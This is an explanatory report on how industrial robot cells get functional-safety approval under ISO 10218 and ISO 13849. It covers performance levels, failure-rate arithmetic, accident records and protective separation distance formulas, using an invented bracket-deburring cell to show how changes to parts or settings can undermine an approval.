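# Functional-safety approval of industrial robot cells, and how dynamic safety zones could allow more change

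## How robot cells are made safe, and who approves them

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that factories use to weld, load machines, assemble products and pack goods. Engineers usually install it with a tool, a supply of parts, surrounding equipment and safeguards, which together form a robot cell. Some safeguards are steel barriers. Others depend on a control system working correctly, such as by stopping the arm when someone comes near, and engineers call this functional safety. Before production starts, someone has to show that the safeguards are adequate and sign for them. This approval of the finished cell usually comes from the firm that built it, without an outside inspector.

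The main rulebook is ISO 10218, a two-part international standard. Its current edition came out in early 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

### An ordinary cell

The cell described here is invented, but it is of a very common kind. It has a robot arm about as long as a person is tall, with a gripper that has two steel fingers. In front of the arm is a fixture, a small table with pins that hold two metal brackets in a known position. An operator walks up, sets two raw brackets on the pins and steps back. The arm picks up each bracket, holds it against a rotating brush that removes the sharp edges, and lays it on a conveyor that leaves through the back of the cell. One cycle takes about a minute, so the operator comes within reach of the arm several hundred times a shift.

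A steel fence closes off three sides of the cell. The front is open so the operator can reach the fixture, and a laser scanner near the floor monitors that side.

### Fences, sensors and permitted contact

A fence is the oldest safeguard, and unlike a sensor, it also stops a bracket that flies out of the gripper. Maintenance staff need a way in, so the rear panel has a gate with an interlock. When the gate opens, a switch detects it and the control system stops the arm, which stays still until someone has closed the gate and pressed a reset button outside. This chain from sensor to stopped motion is one of the bracket cell's several safety functions, which are specified protective actions of the control system.

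If people use an opening too often for a gate to be practical, integrators (the firms that combine the robot, tool, parts and safeguards into a working cell) can fit a light curtain. One post sends parallel infrared beams to another, and the arm stops if a hand or body breaks any beam. Someone who has stepped through and is standing beside the arm breaks no beam, so the integrator must also add a sensor inside the cell or put the reset button where the person pressing it can see the whole floor.

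The bracket cell has a scanner instead. It sweeps a laser beam through a flat plane at about shin height and measures the distance to whatever reflects the light. The integrator draws two areas on a map of the floor. If the scanner detects a person in the inner area, called the protective field, the robot stops. If it detects someone in the surrounding warning field, a lamp lights or the arm slows, so that a passer-by can turn away before causing a stop. Unlike a curtain, the scanner keeps detecting the operator for as long as they stand at the fixture. But it detects only their shins, and an operator who leans forward can reach well past them. The integrator has to allow for that reach when deciding how far out the protective field must begin.

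A fixed protective field must be large enough for the moment in the cycle when the arm moves fastest towards the operator, so it is larger than necessary the rest of the time. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) makes use of this extra space. The control system slows or stops the robot so that the gap between person and robot never falls below the protective separation distance, the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before contact. A person may come closer to a slow arm because it stops sooner than a fast one. The simplest form of SSM needs only fixed fields, with the arm slowing when a person enters the outer field and stopping when they enter the inner one. More elaborate versions measure the positions of the person and the arm and compare the gap with the required distance many times a second.

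Power and force limiting (PFL) allows the arm and a person to touch, but keeps the force and pressure of the contact below a limit for the part of the body concerned. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), a clause-by-clause comparison of the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, reports that the new edition contains limits for 29 body regions. The new edition also separates transient contact, in which the arm bumps a hand that can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the arm pins the hand against something solid such as the fixture. The integrator has to measure forces and pressures in the actual application, and can lower them with rounded edges, larger contact surfaces or padding.

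PFL looks unpromising for the bracket cell. A raw bracket has sharp edges, which concentrate even a modest force on a small patch of skin, and the brush is dangerous however gently the arm moves. Speed is also an obstacle, since Hartmann and colleagues expect that faster applications will often do better with SSM or plain separation in space.

### Collaboration as a property of the application

People in the trade use "collaborative robots", or cobots, to mean light arms with built-in force limits. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 drops the term and describes only applications as collaborative, which Hartmann and colleagues consider one of the most important changes in the text. The 2011 edition dealt with a robot system, meaning the arm, tool and peripheral equipment. A robot application also includes the workpieces, the task program and the machines that support the task. A robot cell is an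 application that an integrator has safeguarded to protect people. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that a cell doesn't need a fence. Scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead.

The change of wording matters in practice. A force-limited arm may be harmless when it hands over foam blocks, but it is not harmless with a raw bracket in its gripper. If the integrator's assessment covers the workpiece and the program, then changing either one changes what was assessed, even if nobody has touched the robot or the scanner.

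Part 1 of the standard is for robot makers and covers only the arm, which the scope text from ISO (2025) describes as "an incomplete machine". Part 2 is for integrators and covers hazards from welding, cutting or machining. It also absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate 2016 specification on collaborative operation, so the method for calculating the protective separation distance is now in a binding annex. Another annex gives guidance on stations where people load and unload parts by hand, as they do at the front of the bracket cell. This guidance includes ways to keep workers from bypassing the safeguards.

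### From risk assessment to signature

Both parts of ISO 10218 now refer to ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, instead of containing their own procedures for judging risk. ISO 12100 sets out the steps to follow, in order.

The integrator first sets the cell's limits of use: what it is for, who will work at it, which parts it will handle, how much room there is, and what misuse is reasonably foreseeable. The integrator then looks for hazards in every phase of the cell's life. In the bracket cell, the arm could strike the operator's head, crush a hand against the fixture or drop a part on a foot, and the brush could catch a sleeve. For each hazard, the integrator estimates how severe and how probable the harm could be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, ISO 12100 prescribes the order of remedies. The integrator first changes the design, for instance by choosing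 a fixture with no gap in which the arm could trap a hand, then adds safeguards such as the fence and the scanner, and uses warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. The integrator repeats the estimate after each measure, since a safeguard can create a new hazard.

For robot cells, Part 2 adds a list of tasks that this assessment must consider. Hartmann and colleagues count 22, up from 10 in the 2011 edition. The additions include commissioning, software integration, reinstallation and "application changes", so an integrator should think about later changes before production starts.

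The last technical step is validation, which means showing by test and analysis that the finished safety functions meet their specification in the actual cell. Someone moves a test object into the protective field, measures how long the arm takes to stop, opens the gate in mid-cycle and records the results. The integrator then stores the settings of the safety functions, which together form the safety configuration. The 2025 edition requires a checksum over such settings, a short number computed from them that changes if anyone alters a value.

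Several parties share this work. The robot maker is responsible for the arm and its built-in safety functions, and supplies the data others need, such as stopping times and the reliability of each function. Part 1 divides arms into two classes. Class I covers robots with a manipulator mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 mm per second, and the reliability requirements for their safety functions are less strict. The bracket robot is heavier and faster, so it falls into Class II. The integrator is responsible for the cell. In the European Union, the integrator normally counts as the manufacturer of the finished machine, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The user is the company that runs the cell, trains the operators and maintains the safeguards. A factory that builds its own cell also takes on the integrator's duties, which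 small firms do not always realise.

Outside certification bodies, such as the German TÜV companies, mostly certify components. A scanner's certificate confirms that it will detect an object of a given size inside the configured field and switch its output off within a stated time, with a stated reliability. The robot's stop function may also have a certificate. Integrators depend on these documents because Part 2 sets reliability requirements for the complete chain. According to IBF Solutions, the default for a stop triggered by a protective device is performance level d, on a scale from a to e. But no scanner certificate covers where the protective field ends. If the integrator draws the edge half a metre too close to the arm, the arm can hit the operator even when every certified component works as certified. The location of that edge is part of the cell's approval, which has to rely on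 the integrator's own calculation and tests for it.

### The accident record

Much of this strictness is a response to deaths. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts three early ones, two of which happened after the victim bypassed a working barrier. In 1979, a machine in a Ford parts store in Michigan crushed Robert Williams, who had climbed into the racks to fetch parts. Nobody found his body for half an hour. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence instead of opening it, which would have cut the power, and a robot arm killed him. In 1984, an American die-cast operator went around an interlocked gate to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the rear end of the robot pinned him.

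*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) provides the most careful US count of these deaths. Layne searched the narratives in the national register of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", checked each hit by hand, and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Of these, 34 involved stationary robots, and in 32 the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The record described the maintenance more closely in 17 cases, 12 of which involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

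So the typical victim had entered the cell because it was not running properly, while the arm still had power, rather than to load parts during normal production. Layne also cites older findings from Japan and Sweden that many robot injuries happen during repair, testing, set-up and programming. Changing cells more often would require more set-up and programming, so people would spend more hours close to an arm that can move.

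Deaths have continued since Layne's data end. *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, includes a worker whom a robot arm crushed in February 2024. The same search for the keyword "robot" also returns a worker who died of natural causes, so the keyword is a loose filter. Different definitions can also change the total considerably. EHS Today reported that an earlier count by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works, found at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is about 50% more than the 41 Layne found over a longer period, and Layne thinks 41 is probably too low.

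Injury records are larger and harder to interpret. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved only medical costs and at most a week off work. A fifth of the claims were for strains and overexertion, such as from lifting parts. In at least 202 cases the robot had no power, so a better stop function would not have prevented the injury. The yearly number of claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and the researchers think newer safety standards may have helped. That is possible, but they could not calculate claim rates without reliable figures for the number of workers.

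Their finding that 76% of the claims involved "collaborative" robots needs even more caution. Reviewers assigned the label based on narratives of one to three sentences, and the data start in 2001, years before force-limited arms were common in factories. Most of these cases probably involved a person working near an ordinary robot, so they are not evidence about PFL or SSM.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, reviewed the reports that US employers must file after an amputation or hospital admission. They found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 and concluded that safeguards need to detect individual limbs and that finger amputations should be reduced first. A scanner at shin height does not detect fingers. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and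 2019, more than 95% in manufacturing.

These numbers are small compared with all deaths at work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2023* (2024) recorded 5,283. Robots may make factories safer on balance. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) reports that an increase of 1.34 robots per thousand workers was associated with 1.2 fewer injuries per hundred full-time workers. But traditional industrial robots worked mainly in cages or cells away from people, so the low death count reflects the risk with that separation in place. Nobody knows what the count would have been with smaller zones, so these figures don't show that the rules are stricter than they need to be.

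Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues coded whether anyone had modified the cell since its approval, which is the most awkward gap for the question of change. In 55% of the Ohio claims, it is unclear even whether the robot had a cage. The records are good evidence that a powered arm within reach of a person can kill, but they can't be used to work out how often a new part, a new program or a shifted fixture had made an existing safeguard inadequate.

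### One description of the cell

The integrator signed off on the bracket cell for one specific setup: this arm and gripper, brackets of this size and weight, this program, the fixture in this place, and an operator who approaches from the front. These details determine where the edge of the scanner's protective field lies.

Suppose the factory wins an order for a bracket that is 20 centimetres longer. The arm now swings the end of the part up to 20 centimetres closer to the operator, and may take longer to stop because of the extra weight. The scanner still works and its certificate still holds, but its protective field may be too small. Somebody has to go back to the risk assessment, work out a new boundary for the field, test it and sign again. This is manageable if the factory makes one bracket for ten years. But a factory that wants to make a different part every week, or use a camera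 to adjust the arm's path to each piece, would constantly have to reopen the assessment unless a single approval could cover more than one configuration of the cell.

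## What a functional-safety guarantee covers and what it holds fixed

Because the bracket is longer, the integrator must redo only part of the cell's approval. Following one safety function from its specification to the signature helps show which part. This function guards the open front of the bracket cell by stopping the robot when a person enters the scanner's protective field.

### Specifying the stop

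ISO 13849-1 is the general standard for control systems that carry out safety functions, and its current edition dates from 2023. DGUV's *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview from the German statutory accident insurers, lists 13 items that a designer must specify for each safety function. For the bracket cell, the designer specifies that a person's leg entering the protective field triggers the function, and that the robot arm must then come to a standstill. The designer also specifies how long the stop may take (say, half a second after the leg enters), in which operating modes the function is active, how often people will trigger it, and what must happen before the arm may move again.

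Another item is what the machine does when it loses power. The arm's brakes close and it comes to rest. But if the gripper needs compressed air to hold the bracket, a loss of pressure could drop the bracket on someone's foot. In a draft of the companion standard ISO 13849-2, ISO (2026) recommends that designers normally reach the safe state by removing energy, but not where the loss of energy creates the hazard, as when a clamp releases a workpiece. A spring that keeps the gripper's fingers closed would solve the problem here.

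Every later test compares the finished function with this specification. If the arm carries a heavier bracket and needs 0.6 seconds to stop, the function no longer meets its specification, even though no component has broken.

### How reliable the stop has to be

The specification includes a required performance level (PL), a grade from a to e for how reliably the function must work. If no standard for the specific machine sets this level, designers can use the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a short decision tree based on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. The bracket robot could injure someone seriously, and the operator comes within its reach several hundred times a shift, so the graph gives PL d if the operator has a fair chance of avoiding the arm and PL e if not.

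That last judgement is hard to make consistently. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition breaks it into five factors, and a hazard that develops too quickly alone justifies the pessimistic answer. Integrators might disagree about whether the bracket robot's hazard develops too quickly. ISO (2023) accepts in the standard's introduction that any method of estimating risk gives varying results, because the criteria are subjective.

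Robot integrators mostly don't have to work out the required performance level (PL) themselves, because a standard for a particular type of machine takes precedence over a general one, and ISO 10218-2 sets default levels. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reproduces some of them. The function that limits the robot to a reduced speed needs PL d, like the scanner's stop, while an emergency stop needs only PL c. An integrator may depart from a default, but only after a more comprehensive risk assessment with more documentation.

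Each performance level corresponds to a range of PFH, the average probability per hour that the safety function fails dangerously. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily doesn't count, because it only interrupts production. A related standard, IEC 62061, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL) instead. The table shows how the two scales correspond. Its last column gives the average time between dangerous failures, which is 1 divided by the PFH, converted to years at 8,760 hours per year.

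| PL | PFH | SIL | Years between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none | 1.1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 to 1,142 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | more than 1,142 |

Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1:2025 requires the arm's own safety functions to meet PL d or SIL 2 in Class II robots, but only PL b or SIL 1 in Class I robots. A Class I robot's safety functions may therefore fail up to ten times as often as PL d allows. The requirement is lower because a Class I arm is light, weak and slow, so it can do little harm by itself.

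### Channels, tests and shared causes

ISO 13849-1 sorts control system structures into five categories. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains them using the previous edition of the standard, which differs from the current one only in details on this topic. Categories B and 1 have a single channel from sensor through logic to output, so one fault can disable the function. Category B reaches at most PL b, while Category 1, which uses well-tried components, reaches at most PL c. Category 1 generally excludes microprocessors because they are too complex to count as well-tried.

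Category 2 adds automatic tests, but the function can still fail between tests. According to DGUV's overview, the tests must run at least 100 times as often as people trigger the function, unless the system tests itself each time the function is triggered and still prevents the hazard. If an operator steps into the field once a minute, the tests must run at least every 0.6 seconds. Category 3 has two channels, so no single fault disables the function. Category 4 must also withstand a build-up of undetected faults.

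A rough calculation shows how much these measures help. A single channel with a mean time to dangerous failure of 50 years has a PFH of 1 / (50 × 8,760), or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is PL c. Suppose we add a second, identical channel, along with automatic tests that stop the robot when they detect a dangerous failure. The tests detect 90% of dangerous failures, a percentage engineers call the diagnostic coverage.

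The function can now fail dangerously in two ways:

- One channel fails unnoticed and the other fails later. Undetected failures occur at a rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so over a 20-year life the probability that a given channel has already failed unnoticed averages about 2%. Multiplying this by the failure rate of the other channel, and doubling it because either channel can fail first, gives about 0.9 × 10⁻⁷.
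- A common cause disables both channels at once. Hauke and colleagues give the example of an overvoltage that affects two standard controllers on the same power supply. If 2% of dangerous failures are of this kind, they add about 0.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The total is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is PL d. Without the automatic tests, the total would be roughly five times as high. With the tests, it would still more than double if 10% of the failures, rather than 2%, affected both channels. So a second channel adds much less protection if it isn't tested or if it shares too much with the first.

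The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d and Category 3 for nearly all safety functions. The new edition gives designers more choice. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) is an interview with two of the control maker's safety specialists about the draft. It describes an alternative that does not require a second channel, SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. The specialists wondered whether single-channel safety systems would now appear in robotics.

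### Adding up the chain

The stop fails if the scanner, the safety controller or the robot's stop function fails, so the integrator adds up their PFH values. Hartmann and colleagues note that the robot maker must now give these figures and response times in the instruction handbook.

Suppose the scanner has a PFH of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, the safety controller 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ and the robot's stop function 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. These values are invented but plausible. The sum is 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, or 30% of the upper limit for PL d. Each part must also reach PL d on its own, because a low total can't compensate for careless development of one part.

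Dividing 1 by 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ gives 3.3 million hours, or about 380 years, between dangerous failures. No scanner will last that long, and designers usually assume a service life of 20 years. The figure means that if 380 such cells ran continuously, about one a year would lose its stop function. A single cell has about a 5% chance of losing it within 20 years.

This conversion assumes a constant failure rate, and an ISO draft technical report on PFH calculation tells users to check that assumption for their system. ASN's *Sécurité des machines*, a catalogue entry for the same part of the standard, adds that different estimation methods can give different results. The difference between 380 and 300 years therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

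A dangerous failure causes an accident only if the arm is also moving towards someone. Luck offers little protection in the bracket cell, because the operator steps into the field about once a minute and would probably be the one to discover the failure.

### Mistakes that have no failure rate

A worn relay contact fails at random, and statistics can describe how often. A systematic fault is a mistake in the product or in how people use it. Hauke and colleagues define it as a fault that someone has to fix by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating methods or documentation. A second identical channel contains the same mistake. They add that excellent failure figures don't help if someone uses a product incorrectly or in the wrong environment. For example, the rotating brush in the bracket cell produces metal dust, and a designer who forgot about the dust could choose a scanner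 that doesn't work reliably there.

Nobody can give a credible failure rate for such mistakes in advance, so the standard prescribes a way of working that should prevent or catch them. The 2023 edition explicitly requires a functional safety plan, which assigns responsibilities from the specification to later modifications. For software, the standard uses the V-model, in which developers break the specification into smaller and smaller parts, write the code, and then test each level against the corresponding part of the specification. The stricter the required performance level, the more measures they have to take.

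The integrator's own safety program for the bracket cell might be a short one that lets the arm move only if the protective field is clear and the gate is closed. According to DGUV, the new edition allows a simplified two-stage process for programs like this, which combine validated function blocks in a restricted programming language. The standard has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

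Even a short program can contain a serious mistake. Hauke and colleagues warn that ordinary control software must never overrule the safety program, and they rule out combining the two with a logical OR. With an OR, the arm could move whenever the production program requested it, even if the field was not clear. Every component would be working as designed, and the PFH would still be 3.0 × 10⁻⁷.

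### Testing the finished stop

According to DGUV's overview, analysis alone is not enough for validation, whatever the category, and the safety functions also need at least a functional test. In the bracket cell, the arm has to stop within the specified half-second limit.

Under the draft of ISO 13849-2, an integrator who builds an already validated subsystem, such as the scanner, into a larger one need not repeat the validation of the subsystem's internal safety principles. But anything that affects the integration still needs validation. The draft gives the settings for a safety controller's inputs as an example.

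Robot makers carry out their own tests. An annex of ISO 10218-1 matches each design requirement with a method of checking it, and Hartmann and colleagues found that this annex had grown from 8 pages to nearly 19. For robots without a safety function that limits stopping time or distance, another annex requires makers to measure stops at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, payload and extension. Testing every combination of these values would take 27 measurements for each kind of stop. The robot will mostly run at values in between, so even an ordinary approval relies on reasoning from a few tested points to a whole range.

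### Settings and checksums

The safety configuration of the bracket cell includes the corners of the protective field, the speed limits, the dimensions of the gripper and the payload. A wrong value can be as dangerous as a broken sensor. ISO 13849-1 therefore has separate rules for parameterization, which means entering these values with software. The rules cover what could corrupt a value, how to check the software tool and how to document each change. Only authorised people may enter the values.

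ISO 10218-1:2025 adds rules for robots, including rules on checksums and identifiers. The integrator enters the settings, checks that the controller has stored them correctly, tests the cell and records the checksum with the approval. A technician can later compare the recorded checksum with the current one. With a 32-bit checksum, a random change to the settings has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of going unnoticed. A password or key switch is still necessary to stop people from changing the settings on purpose.

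But a matching checksum shows only that the settings have not changed. When the factory switches to the bracket that is 20 centimetres longer, the cell changes but the protective field and its checksum stay the same, so checking the stored settings cannot reveal the change.

### Three claims behind one signature

The integrator's signature covers three claims about the stop function. The first is that the hardware rarely fails, which is supported by PFH values, mostly from component makers. The second is that the design contains no systematic fault, which is supported by a careful development process, reviews and tests. The third is that the settings suit this cell, which only someone who knows the cell can establish, usually through calculations and on-site measurements.

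These claims react very differently to changes in production.

| Change | Hardware rarely fails | No systematic fault | Settings suit the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket 20 cm longer | Still holds | Still holds | Check again |
| Fixture 30 cm closer to the operator | Still holds | Still holds | Check again |
| New arm path with the same bracket | Still holds | Still holds | Check again |
| Twice as many cycles per hour | Recalculate wear | Still holds | Check again if the arm moves faster |
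| Different metal, more dust | Still holds if the parts tolerate the dust | Check the scanner's environment | Check the payload |
| Second loading station with its own scanner | Add the new parts | Check the new logic | Check again |
| New scanner of the same model | Still holds | Still holds | Restore the settings, compare checksums and test |

The table simplifies, and an integrator would still have to look at each case. For example, a new arm path could create a place where the arm can trap a hand, and the cell would then need an extra safety function. But the changes that factories want most often, such as new parts, paths and fixture positions, affect the settings and rarely affect the reliability of the hardware.

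The main exception is wear. Suppose a relay switches about 200,000 times a year, once a minute over two shifts, and 10% of such relays fail dangerously within 1 million operations. The standard's formula divides the 1 million operations by a tenth of the yearly operations, which gives a mean time to dangerous failure of 50 years. The factory also has to replace the relay after 5 years to keep the performance level. Doubling the pace halves these figures to 25 years and 2.5 years. Speeding up the cell could therefore invalidate the hardware calculation even if nobody touches a safety component.

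A wrong setting also does more harm than one would expect from the PFH. The bracket cell's stop function may fail once in 380 years on average. But if the edge of its protective field is too close to the arm, the protection is inadequate every time the operator walks in, several hundred times a shift, however good the scanner's electronics are.

### When the machine changes its own settings

If the bracket cell identified each bracket and moved the edge of the protective field to match, the controller could calculate a new field for a bracket first ordered after the approval. The arm would then start work behind a boundary that no one had tested, even if the integrator had tested the field for the short bracket the day before. The checksum would change whether or not the new boundary was correct, so comparing it with the approval record would no longer show whether the boundary was correct.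 If the approval covered one set of stored values, it would no longer apply to anything.

DGUV stresses that the parameterization rules in ISO 13849-1 cover only manual entry by authorised people, not automated parameterization. Designers could still use automated parameterization, but they would have to find another way to show that the system is safe, because the standard's procedure applies only to manually entered settings.

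The same rules also leave out direct control by an operator, and DGUV's example is the speed control of a forklift truck. The truck's speed changes constantly, but a new speed is not a new configuration that needs approval. Engineers treat the driver's command as an input to a fixed function, and they could treat the bracket's length the same way. The integrator would then validate the rule that turns a length into a boundary, and the range of lengths over which it holds. The checksum could cover the rule and its limits, which stay constant while the boundary moves.

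ISO 10218-1:2025 already lists clauses on dynamic limiting of robot motion and on speed and separation monitoring (SSM), in which the permitted motion depends on the current situation (ISO, 2025). Functional safety therefore doesn't require every number to stay fixed. Systems that rewrite their own settings are difficult to approve largely because of the methods used at present.

The new method is harder to verify, though, because the integrator must show that the rule gives a suitable boundary for every bracket in the range. Testing alone can't show this. If length, weight and arm speed can each take 100 values, there are a million combinations, which would take almost two years of continuous testing at one test a minute. The integrator needs an argument that covers the untested cases, for instance that a longer, heavier or faster load never needs a smaller field. Tests with the longest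 and heaviest bracket at full speed would then cover all the others. That argument fails if the controller brakes differently with light loads, or if the rule contains unexpected jumps.

The automatic boundary also makes the hardware claim harder to meet. The sensor that measures the bracket and the computer that calculates the field are now part of the safety function, so the integrator has to include them in the PFH. If they add 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, the total rises to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is still PL d, and the average time between dangerous failures falls from about 380 to 254 years. But an ordinary production camera usually comes with no PFH value, so the integrator can't simply add it to the chain. A mistake in the rule would also be a systematic fault that could affect every bracket instead of a single set of values.

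A more fundamental limit comes from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which implies that no general method can decide for every possible program whether its output will always stay within given bounds. This rules out a universal test for controllers that may rewrite themselves in any way. Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing a rule simple enough to analyse, or by placing fixed limits around a more complicated one.

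Dynamic safety zones still require people to decide in advance what counts as safe and which properties of the cell matter. A rule based on a part's length and weight doesn't account for its other properties. If the next bracket has a coating that gives off flammable dust when brushed, the controller may calculate an adequate protective field and let the robot keep working, because the rule doesn't cover fire.

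## How the size of a safety zone is calculated

The protective separation distance, S, sets the edge of the bracket cell's protective field. It is how far a person and the robot can move towards each other between the person reaching the edge and the robot coming to a standstill, plus allowances for imperfect sensing. An integrator can calculate S once and draw a fixed field, or a control system can recalculate it while the robot moves.

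### Deriving the distance

When the operator walks into the field just as the robot swings towards them, the robot carries on at full speed until the scanner has finished its sweep, the safety controller has processed the signal and the brakes have engaged. This delay is the reaction time, t_r. A robot approaching at speed v_r covers a distance of v_r × t_r before it starts to slow down. It then travels a further distance b, the braking distance, during the stopping time t_s.

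The operator may not have noticed any of this, so the calculation assumes that they keep walking towards the robot at speed v_h until it stops. In that time they cover a distance of v_h × (t_r + t_s).

With a perfect sensor, these three distances would be enough. In practice a hand or foot can get some way past the edge of the field before the sensor responds, which adds the intrusion distance C. The sensor also measures the person's position with some error, and the controller doesn't know exactly where the robot is. Z covers both uncertainties. The complete formula is:

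S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + C + Z

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for a robot that solders motor cables in a Korean factory. ISO/TS 15066 has the same sum in different symbols, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces as S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

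If a robot moving at speed v_r brakes at a constant rate a, its stopping time is v_r / a and its braking distance is v_r² / (2a). Doubling the robot's speed doubles its stopping time and quadruples its braking distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) uses constant deceleration and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s to calculate the size of fixed protective fields.

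Reaction time adds a lot to S because the operator and the robot are both still moving at full speed. If the operator walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1.5 m/s, every extra tenth of a second adds 31 cm. A typical reaction time isn't good enough for the calculation. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the functional-safety standards require worst-case software execution times, and that designers must also consider how the hardware behaves during a fault.

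### The simpler formula for fixed sensors

Light curtains and scanners protected people from presses and saws long before anyone monitored the distance to a moving robot. The standard for positioning them is ISO 13855, which SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* traces back to a European standard of 1998. The third edition appeared in November 2024. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, its basic formula is:

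S = K × T + D_DS + Z

K is the person's speed and T is the total time from detection to safe state, so K × T equals v_h(t_r + t_s). D_DS is the reaching distance and corresponds to C. The formula has no terms for the machine's own movement because the dangerous part of a press stays in place.

K is 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand and 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. If a press stops 0.2 seconds after a hand breaks the light curtain in front of it, the hand can travel 400 mm before the press stops. The 2010 edition added 8 × (d − 14) mm for reaching, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. For a 30 mm curtain this is 128 mm, which brings S to 528 mm. Because S is more than 500 mm, the integrator may repeat the calculation with 1,600 mm/s. The result is 448 mm, but S must then be at least 500 mm, so the curtain goes 500 mm from the press.

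An integrator can apply ISO 13855 to a robot in two ways. One is to treat the whole space in which the robot can move as the hazard zone and measure S from its edge. The robot's own movement then needs no extra term, provided that the robot can't leave this space even while braking. The other way is to measure from the robot itself and add a term for its movement, which Pilz gives as:

S_M = v_0 × T − (d/2) × t_m² + (a/2) × t_SRP/CS²

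Here v_0 is the robot's speed when the person enters, d is its deceleration (not the object size above), t_m is the time it spends braking, a is any acceleration before it brakes, and t_SRP/CS is the reaction time of the safety control system. If the robot keeps a steady speed until it brakes, the last term is zero and S_M equals v_r t_r + b, so the two standards agree on the robot's movement.

| Contribution | Formula used here | ISO/TS 15066 | ISO 13855:2024 |
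|---|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot stops | v_h(t_r + t_s) | S_h | K × T |
| Robot moves before braking | v_r t_r | S_r | part of S_M |
| Robot moves while braking | b | S_s | part of S_M |
| Body passes the edge undetected | C | C | D_DS |
| Uncertainties | Z | Z_d + Z_r | Z |

The last row is only a rough match because, according to Pilz, Z in ISO 13855 can also include an allowance for brakes that lose torque.

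The formulas from ISO/TS 15066 are now in the mandatory Annex L of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218, so they take precedence over ISO 13855 for robot cells.

### Three distances for one cell

The following numbers for the bracket cell are illustrative. The operator walks at 1.6 m/s, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds, and C and Z total 0.3 m. The robot normally brakes at a constant 5 m/s². It moves at 1.5 m/s when it swings towards the fixture and at 0.25 m/s when it holds a bracket against the brush. In the third case it carries a much heavier part, which halves its deceleration to 2.5 m/s².

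| | Fast swing | Slow brushing | Fast swing, heavier part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 0.30 s | 0.05 s | 0.60 s |
| Person's walk | 0.64 m | 0.24 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot before braking | 0.15 m | 0.03 m | 0.15 m |
| Robot while braking | 0.23 m | 0.01 m | 0.45 m |
| C + Z | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| S | about 1.32 m | about 0.57 m | about 2.02 m |

A fixed field has to be deep enough for the fast swing, so the integrator makes it 1.32 m. Brushing needs only 0.57 m. If brushing takes up most of the one-minute cycle, the field is 0.75 m too deep most of the time, and the robot stops for people who are in no danger.

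With the heavier part, the field needs to be 2.02 m deep but is still 1.32 m, which is 0.70 m too short. About two thirds of the shortfall comes from the operator walking for an extra 0.3 seconds, and a third from the longer braking distance. If the operator and the robot headed straight for each other, the robot would still be moving at between 0.5 and 0.9 m/s when they met, depending on how much of the 0.3 m allowance was left. Nobody has touched the scanner or the program, and a production planner may see the new part as a harmless change.

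Few parts would be heavy enough to halve the braking, but even a drop of a fifth, to 4 m/s², raises S to 1.49 m. Braking harder isn't always possible. Bajrami and colleagues note that the drive train and the permissible load on the fixture and workpiece limit how hard a robot with a large payload may brake. The factory could instead slow the robot down. With the heavier part, the 1.32 m field would be adequate up to about 0.92 m/s.

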